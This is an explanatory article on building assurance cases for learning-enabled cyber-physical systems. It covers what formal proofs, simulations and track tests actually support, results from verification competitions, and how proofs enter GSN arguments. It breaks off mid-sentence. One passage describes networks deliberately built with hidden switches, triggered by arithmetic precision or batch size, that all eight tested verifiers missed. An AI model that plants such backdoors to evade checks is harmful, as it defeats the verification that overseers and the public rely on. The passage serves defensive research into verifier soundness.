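# How formal verification, simulation and system tests support assurance cases for learning-enabled cyber-physical systems

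## What is an assurance case, and what do learned components change?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated environment. When the argument concerns safety, engineers call it a safety case. Manufacturers of cars, trains, aircraft and medical devices write safety cases to show regulators and other outsiders why a product is safe enough to put into service. These documents can be long. *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) mentions a preliminary safety case for airport surface surveillance that runs to 200 pages.

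Cars, aircraft and robots are cyber-physical systems, which are machines that software controls through sensors and actuators (such as brakes, motors and rudders). Many now contain learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from programmed rules. Engineers call these systems learning-enabled. Their developers can offer formal proofs, simulation runs and tests of the complete machine as evidence of safety. Each supports a narrower claim than "this machine is safe", so the developers also need an argument that connects the results to that claim.

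### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the brakes stop the car within 40 metres from 80 km/h on dry asphalt". The top-level claim is the one the whole case is meant to support. Evidence is any record that supports a claim, such as a test log, a proof or an inspection report. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the top-level claim, usually through several layers of smaller claims.

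In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) describe each reasoning step as conditional, meaning that the higher claim holds if the claims beneath it and the related assumptions hold. An assumption is a condition that an analysis presupposes, and without it the result does not carry over to the real system. Their example is an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine, which works only if the workers' body heat shows through their clothing. No other component can guarantee that, so the assumption may become a restriction on use, in this case a rule about clothing.

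Companies mostly write their cases as ordinary text, according to Sivakumar and colleagues, while researchers favour the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, sets out its rules in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). In a GSN diagram, a "goal" is a claim, a "solution" is a reference to evidence, a "strategy" explains how smaller goals together support a larger one, and a "justification" gives the reason for a choice.

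The standard's worked example is a factory press. The top goal is that the press is acceptably safe to operate within a particular plant. Three contexts attached to this goal point to the press design, a description of its operation, and the plant. The strategy below the goal is to argue by addressing all identified operating hazards, and its context is the list of those hazards. Each hazard then gets a goal, such as that the risk of the drive machinery trapping an operator's hands is sufficiently mitigated. Below that goal is a simpler one, that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts, followed by one about the adequacy of the design's protection features and, at the bottom, an inspection report. A sibling goal, that the press halts if someone tampers with the cage, needs more argument before evidence can support it directly.

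Newcomers tend to confuse goals, contexts and assumptions. A goal is a claim that the author undertakes to support. A context specifies what the words refer to, such as which press, plant or list. An assumption is a claim that the author deliberately asserts without support, for instance that the engineers have identified all credible hazards. When SCSC mapped GSN onto a common data model for assurance arguments, it represented assumptions as claims labelled "assumed" but did not represent contexts as claims.

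SCSC shows why the difference matters with the example of a system whose claimed failure rate is below one in a million per year. A context box beside that goal reads "System has no common mode failures", meaning that no single cause disables several parts at once. The failure rate depends on that statement, which may well be false. An assumption box would show reviewers that someone has taken it for granted, whereas a context box makes it look like background description.

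Sources disagree about how conclusive an assurance argument can be. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international standard on the structure of assurance cases, defines them as providing a logically sound argument, one whose premises are true and whose conclusion necessarily follows. SCSC treats assurance arguments as generally inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion only probable. The press example supports SCSC's view, because dealing with every hazard on a list makes the press safe only if the list is complete, and nobody can prove that it is.

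SCSC points out that a tidy diagram doesn't make the argument good. It also warns of the opposite problem, "evidence without argument", where a project hands over safety reports without explaining what they are meant to show. Its remedy begins with the author writing an "evidence assertion" for each report, which is a claim about the evidence rather than the system. For example, "No catastrophic single failures have been identified" states what an analysis found. The further claim that no such failures exist needs its own support.

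### What proofs, simulations and tests examine

Formal verification examines a mathematical model of all or part of a system. An engineer states a property precisely, and a proof or an exhaustive analysis then shows that every behaviour of the model has that property. One proof can cover infinitely many inputs, but it applies only to the model. If a car's real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones, the car can fail to stop even though the proof is correct.

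In simulation, a program computes the road, the weather, the other traffic and the physics of the car, and the car's control software (or a stand-in for it) runs inside this simulated world. Each run follows one course of events. If the program draws its runs at random from a stated distribution, statistical methods can turn the number of passes into a lower bound on the probability that the property holds. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool that combines proofs with simulations, notes in a footnote that such a bound is sound "for the simulated system" and leaves the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

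In system testing, engineers run the complete physical machine on a track, on the road, in flight or in the field. The physics is real, so they don't have to show that a model of tyre friction is accurate. However, they can run only a limited number and variety of tests. A team can stage a few hundred braking manoeuvres, but it can't create a snowstorm on demand and won't put a child in front of the car.

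A case also relies on information that none of these activities produces, such as a sensor manufacturer's data sheet. Vin and colleagues let the user enter such information as an assumption with a stated probability and confidence, and they record which conclusions depend on it.

### What learned components change

Requirements engineers have a compact way of writing down what a developer of any controlled machine has to show. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) takes it from the requirements researchers Zave and Jackson:

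$$D, S \models R$$

Here *R* is the requirement, what people want to be true in the world (the car does not hit the one in front). *S* is the specification, what the machine must do (brake fully when the measured distance falls below a threshold). *D* is the set of domain assumptions, facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does (a braked car on a dry road slows down at a certain rate). The formula means that *D* and *S* together must guarantee *R*. With a learned component, nobody has written *S* out in full, and part of *D* is implicit in the training data.

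Pedestrian recognition is the standard example of a task that is hard to specify. Building on earlier work by Spanfelner and others, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) ask in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, "What is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) considers Merriam-Webster's definition, "a person going on foot", but read strictly, this excludes a child sitting on the kerb or a man in a wheelchair. "Person" is closer to the intent, but the component receives pixels. Machine learning is used because nobody can state a rule for which arrangements of pixels are persons.

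Control is easier to specify than perception. According to *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021), the desired properties of a controller usually have a precise mathematical form, but the natural requirement on perception, to detect everything that matters to the control decision and nothing else, does not. The training data then acts as an implicit specification for perception.

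Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set is a poor substitute for a specification. A specification covers every possible input, including those nobody has thought of, while a training set is a finite sample that may not be representative. Dangerous situations are often rare, so even a representative sample may contain few of them. Road conditions also drift away from those in the data. Successful training does not count as verification either, because the training procedure is designed to fit the examples. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the same problem as an open "long tail" of unusual cases, in which new cases keep appearing because the world keeps changing.

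Developers can at least write requirements for the data. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is a published safety case for a learned pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system. Its data requirements include that every image shows a road from a vehicle's perspective and that every image with pedestrians contains exactly one. These requirements are precise and checkable, but the second means that no image shows two people crossing side by side. Developers have to include that limit in the system's operational design domain, the description of where it may be used.

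Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much of normal practice remains usable when a component lacks a specification or an implementation that people can understand. They scored the verification and testing methods among the 83 methods in the software part of ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, giving highly recommended methods double weight. Without a specification, but with an understandable implementation, about half remain usable (0.50 for verification and 0.52 for testing). With a specification, but without an understandable implementation, the score is 0.97 for testing and 0.26 for verification. A neural network that detects pedestrians has neither a specification nor an understandable implementation. The scores measure how well the standard's methods apply to a component, not how dangerous the component is.

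None of this makes a trained network random. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, treats it as a fixed function *f* that approximates a true but usually unknown function *g*. Once training has stopped, the same input always gives the same output, right or wrong. Chance enters through the inputs. Pai defines the probability of failure as the total probability of the inputs on which the network is wrong:

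$$\Pr(f(x) \neq g(x)) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ equals 1 if the output for *x* is incorrect and 0 otherwise, and $\Pr(x)$ is the probability of meeting *x* in use. Together, these probabilities form the operational profile. Suppose a network fails on every image with a low sun in the frame and on no others. It fails 1% of the time in a region where 1% of images have a low sun, and 10% of the time in a region where 10% do. A failure rate for a learned component therefore means little without the operational profile it was measured under.

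Inputs that cause errors need not look unusual, either. *Model-Based Design for CPS with Learning-Enabled Components* (Hartsell, Mahadevan et al., 2019) cites research in which small changes to an input made a network give an incorrect answer with high confidence. Engineers who test mechanical parts rely on similar conditions giving similar results, but that assumption is unsafe for a neural network. The paper adds that when a network meets a situation its training did not cover, the rest of the system may have no sign that the output is bad.

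Retraining can change every weight in a network at once, whereas a programmer who fixes a conventional bug can usually point to the lines that changed. Vin and colleagues note that even a small change of this kind can invalidate all the analysis done so far. In the interview study *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), a single practitioner described a similar sensitivity earlier in development, where slight errors in sensor, calibration or annotation requirements can lead to "complete degradation of the entire system".

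### A car that brakes by itself

A simplified car from Vin and colleagues illustrates these difficulties. It has automatic emergency braking and follows another vehicle. A radar, a laser sensor and a learned camera system each estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead, and a median filter outputs the middle estimate. With readings of 31, 30 and 55 metres, the filter outputs 31. One badly wrong reading therefore does little harm, but if two are badly wrong in the same direction, the output is too. A controller compares the filtered distance with a danger threshold that depends on the car's speed, and triggers full braking if the distance is too short. The brakes slow the car and the sensors measure a new distance, in a cycle that engineers call a closed loop.

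Specifying the camera's output is easier than specifying the pedestrian, because the output is only a number that should stay within, say, one metre of the true distance. The inputs are harder to specify, because the requirement should hold for every image of a road with a vehicle ahead, including images of trailers, lorries on their sides and a boat on a tow bar. In the published case study, Vin and colleagues avoid this problem by modelling the camera as the true distance plus a little random noise, without running a network.

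Suppose the developers of such a car, with a real network in it, have three results: "the verifier returned true", "9,990 of 10,000 runs passed" and "no collision on the track". All three are evidence assertions, but about different things. "True" might mean that the controller orders full braking whenever the filtered distance is below the threshold. That remains true even when radar and camera both report 80 metres for a car 10 metres away. The simulation score estimates a failure rate of one in a thousand for the mix of roads and weather that the engineers programmed, which may not resemble real traffic, and the score alone does not distinguish a near miss from a fatal crash. The track result is about a real car, but it covers only the manoeuvres that the test team tried and the software installed that week.

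No tool outputs the statement "the car is acceptably safe." SCSC leaves "acceptably safe" undefined at the top of a case because the argument underneath has to supply its meaning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that a verified property of a learned model gives practical assurance only when it is connected to the requirements of the surrounding system, and that a strong benchmark score does not establish that the integrated system behaves correctly.

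Making that connection requires side claims, which must hold before a piece of evidence supports anything. For the proof to count as evidence, the verifier must be sound, meaning that it never returns "true" for a false statement. The formula must also express what the engineers meant, and the model must match the code in the car. The simulation needs a side claim about simulator validity, the degree to which simulated results match those of the real system for the purpose at hand. The track test needs a side claim that the car on the track and the car on sale brake alike.

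## What does a verification result on a learned component claim?

An assurance case has to get from a proof about a model to a claim about the real machine. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of the assumptions behind such proofs, express the step from one to the other as a formula:

$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \land (u \models A) \Rightarrow (w, e \models G)$$

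The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies", $\land$ means "and", and $\Rightarrow$ means "implies". For the car with automatic emergency braking, the letters stand for the following:

- $m$ is the model: equations for speed and braking, the control rule, and a description of what the sensors report.
- $x$ stands for the offline artifacts, which exist before the car drives, such as the trained camera network, its training images and the calibration logs.
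- $\hat{G}$ is the abstract guarantee, the property that someone has proved of $m$ and $x$. An example is "the modelled car stops within 40 metres from 80 km/h".
- $w$ is the real car, with its tyres, brake pads and computer.
- $e$ is the environment it meets in operation, such as the road surface, the light and the traffic.
- $G$ is the operational guarantee, the claim that the real car stops within 40 metres on the real road.
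- $A$ is the assumption that connects the model to the car, and $u$ is the whole configuration $(w, e, m, x)$ that has to satisfy it.

Suppose the modelled brakes slow the car by 6.2 m/s². A car with speed $v$ and deceleration $a$ stops in a distance of $v^2/2a$, which is 40 metres from 80 km/h. If the real brakes achieve only 4 m/s² on a wet road, the car needs 62 metres. $A$ is then false, and we can't infer from the formula whether $G$ holds.

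Assumptions can also concern data. Li and colleagues give the example of "no distribution shift", meaning that observations in operation follow the same statistical distribution as the data used to build the model.

The verifier covers only the part of the formula about $m$ and $x$. Developers need separate evidence for $A$. They must also argue that $A$ is complete, because the implication fails if $A$ omits a condition that matters.

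### Small changes to one picture

Local robustness is a common property to verify in image networks. The verifier starts from one picture $z_0$, lets every pixel value change by at most $\varepsilon$, and checks whether the network's label stays the same:

$$\forall z:\ \|z - z_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \text{label}(z) = \text{label}(z_0)$$

The expression $\|z - z_0\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. With $\varepsilon = 2/255$, each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, can rise or fall by up to 2. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, that allows up to $5^{3072}$ different pictures, too many to test one by one. Verifiers instead pass whole ranges of values through the network, layer by layer, and compute bounds on the output. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds, the verifier splits the problem into smaller ones and computes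 bounds for each.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers. It includes figures for networks that their developers trained to be easy to verify. One sorts small photographs into ten classes and labels 83.54% of 10,000 test pictures correctly. For $\varepsilon = 2/255$, a verifier could prove that the network's labels were both correct and robust for 66.04% of the pictures. It ran out of time on another 6.58% after 1,000 seconds. A similar network for $\varepsilon = 8/255$ labels 57.19% of the pictures correctly, and a verifier could prove the labels both correct and robust for 35.49%.

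The result for the first network supports the claim that, for 66% of these test pictures, no change of up to two steps per colour value leads to a wrong label. It does not cover pictures the camera takes later, or rain on the lens, which changes many pixels by far more than two steps. It therefore doesn't show that the network "withstands disturbances 66% of the time".

Robustness does not imply correctness, either. A network that answers "no vehicle" to every picture is perfectly robust.

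Some researchers verify against physical changes instead of pixel changes, but the permitted changes can still be tiny. One set of problems in the contest involves camera movement on an indoor robot, with examples of a 0.01 mm shift and a 0.00025-degree rotation. Describing a result for movements this small as "robust to camera movement" would mislead almost every reader.

### Every input in a region

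An input-output property covers a whole region of inputs rather than starting from a particular example. For a braking controller, it could be "whenever the reported distance is below 20 metres and the speed is between 10 and 30 m/s, the network orders full braking". This works well if the inputs are a few physical quantities. A standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, that advise pilots which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. A proof covers every combination of the five inputs in the region, including untested ones. As with the braking controller, though, it applies to the reported values, which may be wrong.

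This doesn't work directly for a camera network, because of the specification problem with pixels. One set of problems in the 2026 contest avoids that problem by placing a learned image generator in front of the network. The generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The network then estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier lets the five inputs vary over small ranges and checks that the estimate stays within a slightly wider range around the requested distance.

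The proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw from those inputs, so it does not by itself show that the network "measures distance accurately", as a developer might want to report. To say anything about real pictures, the developer has to assume that the generator can reproduce what the real camera records, and nothing in the proof supports that assumption.

### The network in a closed loop

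Closed-loop reachability analysis examines the network together with equations for the machine it controls. The tool starts with a set of possible initial states, such as a range of positions and speeds. It bounds the network's possible commands, calculates where those commands could take the machine by the next control step, and repeats this until the end of a chosen period. If the calculated states include no unsafe ones, the machine in the model is safe for that period from any of those initial states. An unsafe state in the results may be a false alarm, because the calculated set is usually larger than the set of states the modeled machine can reach.

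Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a comparison of four such tools on 12 problems. One is a cruise control with a network of five layers of 20 neurons. All four tools proved it safe, in between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds. "The cruise control keeps a safe distance" is a tempting summary, but the result actually supports this claim:

> Two modelled cars start 79 to 100 metres apart, the rear one at 30 to 30.2 m/s and the front one at 32 to 32.2 m/s. The front car then receives a braking command of −2 m/s². For the next five seconds, the gap stays at least 10 metres plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds.

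The claim does not cover harder braking, a third car that cuts in, or anything after the first five seconds. It also does not cover perception, because the network receives the true gap and speeds as inputs.

A modeling detail can change whether a property is proved or violated. In a pendulum-balancing problem, three tools modeled the network as updating its command every 0.05 seconds and holding it in between, and they proved the property. The fourth tool, immrax, modeled the updates as continuous and found a violation. Both results are correct for their models, so a developer has to know which model matches the real controller.

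Assumptions about people matter in the same way. VerticalCAS is a set of networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot may follow the advice more or less sharply. Two tools proved that an aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second avoids the other aircraft if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration. The same tools found a collision course (a near miss, by the problem's definition) if the pilot always makes the worst permitted choice.

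Sometimes a tool proves a claim only after its users have shrunk the set of initial states. The tool CORA has a tick in the results table for balancing a pole on a cart, but only for an initial set with each range cut to 40% of its original length. An assurance case that cited the tick without this condition would overstate the result.

### A probability instead of a yes or no

Probabilistic model checking computes the probability that a system reaches a bad state. An engineer describes the system as a set of states, with a probability for each move from one state to another. An image network is too large to fit into such a model, so engineers can replace it with error rates from test data.

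Suppose the camera network misses the vehicle in 5% of test pictures, and the car brakes if the network detects the vehicle in at least one of three successive pictures. If the misses are independent, the probability that the network misses the vehicle in all three is $0.05^3 = 0.000125$, or one in 8,000.

Suppose the network misses every picture in the 1% of encounters with a low sun, and 4.04% of pictures otherwise. The average is still 5%, but the probability of three misses in a row rises to about one in 100. A claim that "the car fails to brake once in 8,000 encounters" therefore needs evidence that real misses are independent. The model checker's result supports that rate only for a model with independent misses.

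### Early safety arguments that used these results

Kaur, Ivanov and colleagues (2020), in *Assurance Case Patterns for Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Neural Networks*, built the split between model and reality into the structure of the argument. Their top-level claim rests on two others: that the model, combined with the actual network, is safe, and that the model is valid for the real system. They offer two patterns for supporting the claim about the model:

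- In the modular pattern, engineers choose a property that the network should have, such as never missing a vehicle. They show that the rest of the modelled system is safe with any component that has this property, and they show separately that the network has it.
- In the holistic pattern, a single tool analyses the network and the model together, so nobody has to write a specification for the network.

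Kaur and colleagues applied the holistic pattern to a small autonomous racing car that drives along an empty hallway at up to 5 m/s. A laser scanner measures the distance to the walls in 1,081 directions, and a small neural network steers. The tool Verisig proved that the modelled car never touches a wall when it starts from a given set of positions. The support for the model's validity was weaker. Kaur and colleagues argued that their equations of motion suit slow cars that steer with their front wheels. Their scanner model assumed no noise and a known hallway, so it would be wrong if a person walked through.

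One example of the modular pattern is a car with emergency braking that approaches a stationary car on a desert highway. Beyond 30 metres, the braking system relies entirely on a network that processes camera images of 1,000 by 600 pixels. Verifiers at the time could not handle images that large, so the argument relied on falsification, a search for a counterexample. The search varied only the position of the stationary car and used a simplified approximation of the network to choose which positions to check.

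A search that finds no counterexample does not prove that none exists. Kaur and colleagues also give no support for the claims that the stand-in reveals every error of the real network and that the model of the car is accurate. They present both cases purely as illustrations and don't try to convince readers that the cars are safe.

In a 2023 workshop paper, *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues applied the modular approach to an artificial pancreas, which measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose and doses insulin. Its network predicts glucose for the next 30 minutes from an hour of glucose, insulin and meal data. The network is tiny, with layers of 8, 8 and 6 neurons.

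The typical prediction error on test data was 3.03 mg/dL, far below the permitted 12. The team then wrote properties based on human physiology, such as that glucose rises after a large meal, and checked them with a verifier. The network violated every property when the input ranges spanned the whole dataset. The team narrowed the ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error until some properties held.

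One property that held was that the network predicts a level above 200 mg/dL after a certain meal for a patient with a steady reading of 180. When the team widened the starting range to between 180 and 183, the property failed. The proof covers one meal size at one time, with one starting level and a fixed insulin dose, so it would be a serious overstatement to say "We formally verified that the network responds correctly to meals." A larger network satisfied this property over the wider range but violated another that the smaller one had satisfied, so a proof for one network does not carry over to another that does the same job.

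Much of the argument relied on data rather than proof. The team used tests to support the accuracy claim and proposed tests for the claim that the network works for different patients. All the data came from a simulator with 30 virtual patients, and the team discarded ten of them because their records contained negative glucose values. The records included no exercise and no elderly patients, and 99.75% of the samples were in the normal glucose range, although dangerous prediction errors matter most outside that range. The team gave no argument for the claim that the network would be safe once installed in the device.

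### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have improved considerably since those cases. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. In 2026, there were 13 tools and 24 sets, with 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent, and the organisers recorded no incorrect result for it.

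Developers can't use the 94% success rate to predict whether a verifier will work on their own network, because it comes from problems that researchers selected for a contest. The largest network in the contest has 138 million parameters, but it appears in only 18 problems, some of which change just one pixel. The people who proposed other problems shrank their networks to make verification feasible. The vision transformers, a type of image network, have only two or three layers and label about 60% of their test pictures correctly. An object detector takes 52-by-52-pixel pictures, while the camera in Kaur and colleagues' braking car produces over 200 times as many pixels.

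Closed-loop analysis is further behind. In Sasaki and colleagues' comparison, no controller has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, and none could prove the full claim about a spacecraft docking with another. A developer can therefore hope to verify a small steering or braking controller in a closed loop, but not a full-size camera network together with the car.

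### When a verifier is wrong

An unsound verifier is hard to notice unless somebody finds a counterexample to something it claims to have proved. In the 2023 contest, the tool Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set about vision transformers. No other tool found a counterexample, but the proofs were later found to be unsound because of a fault in the use of an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recount this episode in *SoundnessBench* and offer a way to catch such errors. They trained 26 networks to answer wrongly at selected points but correctly at the points an automated attack would normally find. They then discarded any planted error that a stronger attack could find. This left 206 hidden counterexamples, and a verifier that reports a proof for a problem containing one must be wrong. The test exposed bugs in three leading tools, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

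A version of this test is now part of the contest. In 2026, the organisers counted one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum (the tool used for the artificial-pancreas proofs) and 94 for NeuralSAT. The counts include alleged violations without a valid counterexample, so not all of them are false proofs. They are still a reason for an assessor to ask which tool and version produced a result.

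Even checking a counterexample can be difficult. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this could make two contradictory answers count as correct, if one tool proved the exact property and another found a counterexample just outside its limits. The 2026 rules require the input to meet its limits exactly. If the output misses its limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool avoids a penalty, but its answer no longer counts against a competing proof.

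### The network on the chip

A proof usually treats the network as an exact function of real numbers. The computer in the deployed system rounds after almost every operation, so it runs a slightly different function. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to show that two verifiers were unsound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) argues more broadly that a verifier can bound the exact output correctly and still fail to bound the output of the deployed network.

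A computer's answer to a sum can depend on the precision it uses and the order of operations. Single precision, which stores each number in 32 bits, can't represent $2^{24} + 1$ and rounds it to $2^{24}$, so $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0. Double precision, with 64 bits, gives 1. Even in double precision, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0, but $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. A neural network adds up long lists of numbers, and their order can depend on the processor, the software library and how many pictures the computer processes at once.

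Szász and colleagues used these differences to build hidden switches into a network that reads handwritten digits. They added neurons so that the result of such a sum determined whether the network worked normally. One version had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run on one graphics processor with one software library, had 98.11% accuracy when it processed ten pictures at a time and 0.11% when it processed one. All eight verifiers in the study missed both the precision-dependent switch and the hardest of the order-dependent switches.

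These networks were deliberately sabotaged, so the results don't imply that rounding often breaks ordinary ones, where a safety margin can deal with the problem. Suppose a verifier proves that the score for "brake" always exceeds its threshold by at least 0.01, and engineers show that the chip's score never differs from the exact one by more than 0.0001. Then the chip's score also exceeds the threshold, and the real car brakes too. The limit on the difference becomes part of the assumption $A$ and needs its own evidence, particularly if the network comes from an outside supplier.

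Quantisation can cause much larger differences. Engineers often store a network's weights with fewer digits so that the network fits on a small chip. Rounding each weight to the nearest hundredth can change it by up to 0.005. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1, the weighted sum can then change by up to 5. A proof about the original network doesn't cover the quantised one, so engineers have to verify the quantised network or prove a limit on how much the two networks' outputs differ.

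Szász and colleagues expect a verifier for deployed networks to need strong assumptions about the computer, such as a fixed, known order of operations that the verifier can copy. They also point to fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and so has a known limit on its rounding error. A quantised network that uses it may therefore be easier to verify as it actually runs.

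## How does a proof become part of the argument?

Developers can include a proof in an assurance case as a single item of evidence. The diagram then shows a claim such as "the aileron controller is correct", supported by one GSN solution that points to a verification report. Alternatively, developers can show the steps of the proof in the diagram as claims, each with its own evidence.

Denney and Pai (2013), in *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification*, observed that most cases used closed items. They objected that a reader can't tell from such an item why the tool's output deserves trust, or whether that output fits the claim above the item. Suppose the tool proved only 47 of the 48 proof obligations listed in a report. A reviewer who sees only a closed item would have to open the report to learn that a proof is missing, whereas if the developers unfold the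 proof, the diagram shows the gap.

### From source code to a branch of the argument

Denney and Pai worked at NASA's Ames Research Center on AdvoCATE, a program for building assurance cases. They demonstrated their method on the Swift, an unmanned aircraft. One claim in the safety case for its autopilot is that the software correctly computes the control value for the ailerons during descent. (Ailerons are hinged surfaces on the wings that make an aircraft roll.)

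An engineer first translates this claim into the input language of AutoCert, a tool that analyses source code. The translation consists of requirements and assumptions about particular variables in the code. AdvoCATE keeps the original claim in the diagram and puts the formal version below it, so a reviewer can compare the two.

The translated claim needs supporting information. Denney and Pai, in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, recommend adding three things to any claim that a software function is correct: the specification as context, an assumption that the specification is valid, and a justification of why the function matters for safety. For the ailerons, the justification is that the Swift's safety analysis had identified this as a safety requirement.

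AutoCert then looks for invariants, which are statements that hold every time the program reaches a particular line. It uses them to generate proof obligations and passes these to automated theorem provers. The following lines are a made-up example, much simpler than the Swift's code:

```
1  cmd = gain * error
2  if cmd > 20 then cmd = 20
3  if cmd < -20 then cmd = -20
```

The requirement is that `cmd` lies between −20 and 20 after line 3. A useful invariant is that `cmd` is at most 20 after line 2. If $c$ is the value of `cmd` just before a line runs, the obligation for line 2 is:

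$$(c > 20 \Rightarrow 20 \le 20) \land (c \le 20 \Rightarrow c \le 20)$$

The obligation for line 3 is:

$$c \le 20 \Rightarrow \big[(c < -20 \Rightarrow -20 \le -20 \le 20) \land (c \ge -20 \Rightarrow -20 \le c \le 20)\big]$$

The two halves of each formula cover the two outcomes of the `if`. The formulas no longer mention the program, so a theorem prover can treat them as pure logic. The formula for line 3 begins with $c \le 20$, the invariant from line 2, so the result for line 3 depends on the result for line 2. AutoCert writes such dependencies to a file, together with the invariants, the obligations, the axioms it used and links to the proofs.

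The next step is to turn this file into a diagram. Denney and Pai use a pattern (a GSN diagram with blanks) and a "pattern data table" that lists the values for the blanks. For line 2 of the example, the table would contain the property ("`cmd` is at most 20"), the location ("after line 2"), the obligation, and a link to its proof.

The pattern's top claim is that a formal property holds at a given location in the code. A strategy splits this claim into smaller ones. Some have the same form as the top claim, so the pattern contains a loop, and AdvoCATE draws the same piece of diagram again for each. The rest are proof obligations. Each obligation is supported by a claim that a proof of it exists, with the proof as evidence, and a context box names the theorem prover.

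In the example, the claim "`cmd` lies between −20 and 20 after line 3" splits into the obligation for line 3 and the claim "`cmd` is at most 20 after line 2". That claim has the same form, so AdvoCATE runs the loop once more and ends with the obligation for line 2. For real code, AutoCert's output determines the number of repetitions.

Finally, AdvoCATE attaches the finished branch below the formal claim in the autopilot's safety case. A reviewer can follow the branch from the claim about the ailerons down to a single proof, or collapse it to hide the details.

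The pattern also allows for failures. If AutoCert can't split a property any further or can't generate an obligation for it, the diagram shows inspection as the strategy instead, and a person has to examine the code. Denney and Pai don't describe a separate branch for an obligation that AutoCert generates but the prover can't prove. In that case, the claim that a proof exists has no evidence below it, and whoever writes the assurance case should mark it with a hollow diamond, the GSN symbol for an undeveloped claim. In both cases, a reader can trace the gap to a specific place in the code.

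Even a complete branch of the argument can be misleading. Its proofs rely on axioms about the subject matter, and Denney and Pai note that engineers may inspect these axioms, test them against an executable model, or simply assume them. The requirement may also be too weak. If someone connects the ailerons the wrong way round, the aircraft rolls left instead of right, but `cmd` still lies between −20 and 20.

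Unfolding a proof is most useful when its steps mean something to the reader, as they do for "`cmd` is at most 20 after line 2". A proof about a neural network is less likely to have such steps. AutoCert could show that the code multiplies matrices correctly, but the network's behaviour depends on its weights. A network verifier often splits the range of inputs into thousands of smaller ranges, and a reviewer would learn little from a separate claim about each. For a network, it makes more sense to unfold the conditions of the proof, such as which network and inputs it covers and which tool produced it.

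### One rover, several tools

A single tool can rarely verify a whole robot. *Integrated Formal Methods for Constructing Assurance Cases* (Cârlan, Beyene and Rueß, 2016) points out that safety standards encourage developers to combine formal methods when one isn't enough, but don't specify how. *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance* (Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues, 2021) used the assurance case to connect results from different tools.

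Their example is a rover that inspects an indoor area, which they model as a square grid. It drives to cells that are hotter than expected, avoids obstacles and recharges when necessary. The team made up the rover for the study and didn't implement all of it, so they call their safety case an interim version.

A hazard analysis identified 25 hazards. The two at the top were losing the rover and finishing the inspection before visiting all the hot points. The team wrote 28 requirements in response. Three of them concern the whole system: the rover shall not run out of battery, shall not collide with an obstacle, and shall visit all reachable hot points.

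To check these system-level requirements, the team drew the rover's architecture in Simulink, a modelling program, and gave the components contracts. CoCoSim translated the model into Lustre, a simple programming language. The team then used the model checker Kind 2 to try to prove that the system meets its requirements if every component satisfies its contract.

A result from Kind 2 doesn't support a claim about the rover by itself. In the safety case, it comes with four side claims:

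- The formal requirement correctly expresses the one in English.
- The results from CoCoSim are trustworthy.
- The different models of the design are consistent.
- The verification result is valid for this requirement, given the properties of other components and the implicit assumptions it relies on.

The side claim about correct formalisation is harder to support than it looks. One requirement was that the rover shall select the charging station as its next destination "whenever the recharge flag is set to true". The team wrote it in the restricted English of FRET, a NASA tool that translates requirements into logic, and FRET produced this formula:

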